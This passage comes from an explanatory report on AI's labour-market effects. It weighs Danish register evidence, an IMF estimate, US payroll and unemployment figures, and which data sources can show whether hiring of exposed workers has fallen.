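Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for individual workers or whole workplaces. They could rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version of the study, titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported the same result for intensive users, early adopters and early-career jobs.

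A limit of 2 percent is far more precise than anything economists could infer from postings. But the study relies on differences in who adopted chatbots, and a graduate who never got a job can't be counted among the workers who use them. The workplace results would show lost hiring if workplaces that adopted AI cut hiring more than others. If all employers in an occupation became more cautious at once, perhaps because they expected AI to improve, comparing them would show little.

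Timing explains only part of the contrast with the American payrolls. The Danish records end before AI agents came into wide use, but the ADP data already showed a gap of about 13 points by 2024. Strict employment law is also an unlikely explanation, since Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. The results may differ because the Danish study measures what happens where people adopt AI, while the ADP study measures how young workers fare in occupations that AI could affect.

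Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers reorganized tasks and that AI adoption was linked to people changing occupation, but they found no net change in hours or earnings. The number and content of Danish job postings could therefore have changed considerably while the hours people worked stayed the same.

### The IMF's five-year estimate

The IMF has one result that links advertised demand to employment. Jaumotte and colleagues estimate that where AI skills were in high demand, employment in vulnerable occupations was 3.6 percent lower after five years. That is a modest loss, about 0.7 percent a year. In the example with a million workers and a 30 percent leaving rate, a permanent 4.3 percent cut in hiring would produce it. If hires fell as much as postings, a drop less than half the size of the relative decline in Asian postings would be enough.

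The estimate is probably weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect. Jaumotte and colleagues published their note in January 2026 and measured employment five years after the postings, so the postings must date from around 2020 or earlier. Employers then mostly wanted older AI skills, such as building systems that predict sales or detect fraud. The result suggests that demand for AI skills and weaker employment in vulnerable occupations can occur together, but generative AI might have a larger or smaller effect.

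In her January essay, Georgieva also reports that regional employment in the United States rose by 1.3 percent for each additional percentage point in the share of postings asking for new skills of any kind. A region can therefore gain jobs overall while its vulnerable occupations shrink. But the growth could have come first, because firms that need new skills may prefer to set up in regions that are already growing.

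### Low unemployment and fewer openings

The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026 and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Neither figure rules out a large decline in hiring.

The change in jobs equals hires minus separations, both of which are much larger than the change itself. The annual totals from EACCNY work out to about 5 million hires and 5 million separations a month. The economy would lose 6,000 jobs with 5,000,000 hires and 5,006,000 separations, but it would lose the same number if hires were a tenth lower, at 4,500,000, and separations were 4,506,000. A loss of 6,000 is also far smaller than the survey's margin of error, which is over 100,000.

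The unemployment rate only includes people who have no work and are looking for it. A marketing graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed. If she instead enrolls in a master's program and stops looking for work, she isn't in the labor force. Someone who would like to change jobs but finds no openings also counts as employed. The World Economic Forum cites LinkedIn's finding that just over half of people say they are job hunting in 2026, and most of them presumably already have work.

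The affected group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. Their employment is now 21 points lower, relative to its starting level, than if it had grown like that of their less exposed peers. As a share of all employment, the shortfall is at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2 percent

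Even if the shortfall applied to the whole country and every missing worker were unemployed, it would raise the unemployment rate by only about 1 percentage point. But many of these people will have found other work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 percent.

The Axios article *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment. This situation is hard on job seekers but comfortable for people with jobs, and it depends on separations staying low. If a recession led employers to dismiss more people while hiring was still slow, unemployment could rise quickly because those who lost their jobs would find fewer openings than usual.

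### Which data answer which question

An economist with access to both job postings and payroll records could match them by employer and trace an advertisement to the person hired. Without that match, economists need separate sources to study advertised jobs and employment.

| Question | Can postings answer it? | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Are employers who recruit online advertising fewer exposed jobs relative to others? | Well | Postings from the same websites throughout |
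| Which skills do employers ask for? | Well | The full text of the advertisements |
| When did employers change their recruiting? | Well, if the dates are reliable | New postings by month, starting well before 2022 |
| Do employers have fewer positions to fill? | Partly | Vacancy surveys that record occupation |
| Are employers hiring fewer people? | Partly | Payroll or tax records of new employees |
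| Are beginners losing out? | Partly | Payroll records with workers' ages |
| What do the jobs pay? | Partly, as offers | Payroll or tax records, including bonuses |
| Did AI cause the change? | Partly, by ruling out some other causes | Records of when and why each firm adopted AI, linked to its hiring |
| Are employers dismissing more people? | Not at all | Unemployment insurance claims and payroll records |
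| Are people working fewer hours? | Not at all | Government records of hours, as in Denmark |
| Has employment in exposed occupations fallen? | Not at all | Payroll records checked against large household surveys |
| What happens to people who leave an occupation or never get in? | Not at all | Records that follow the same people from school through several jobs |
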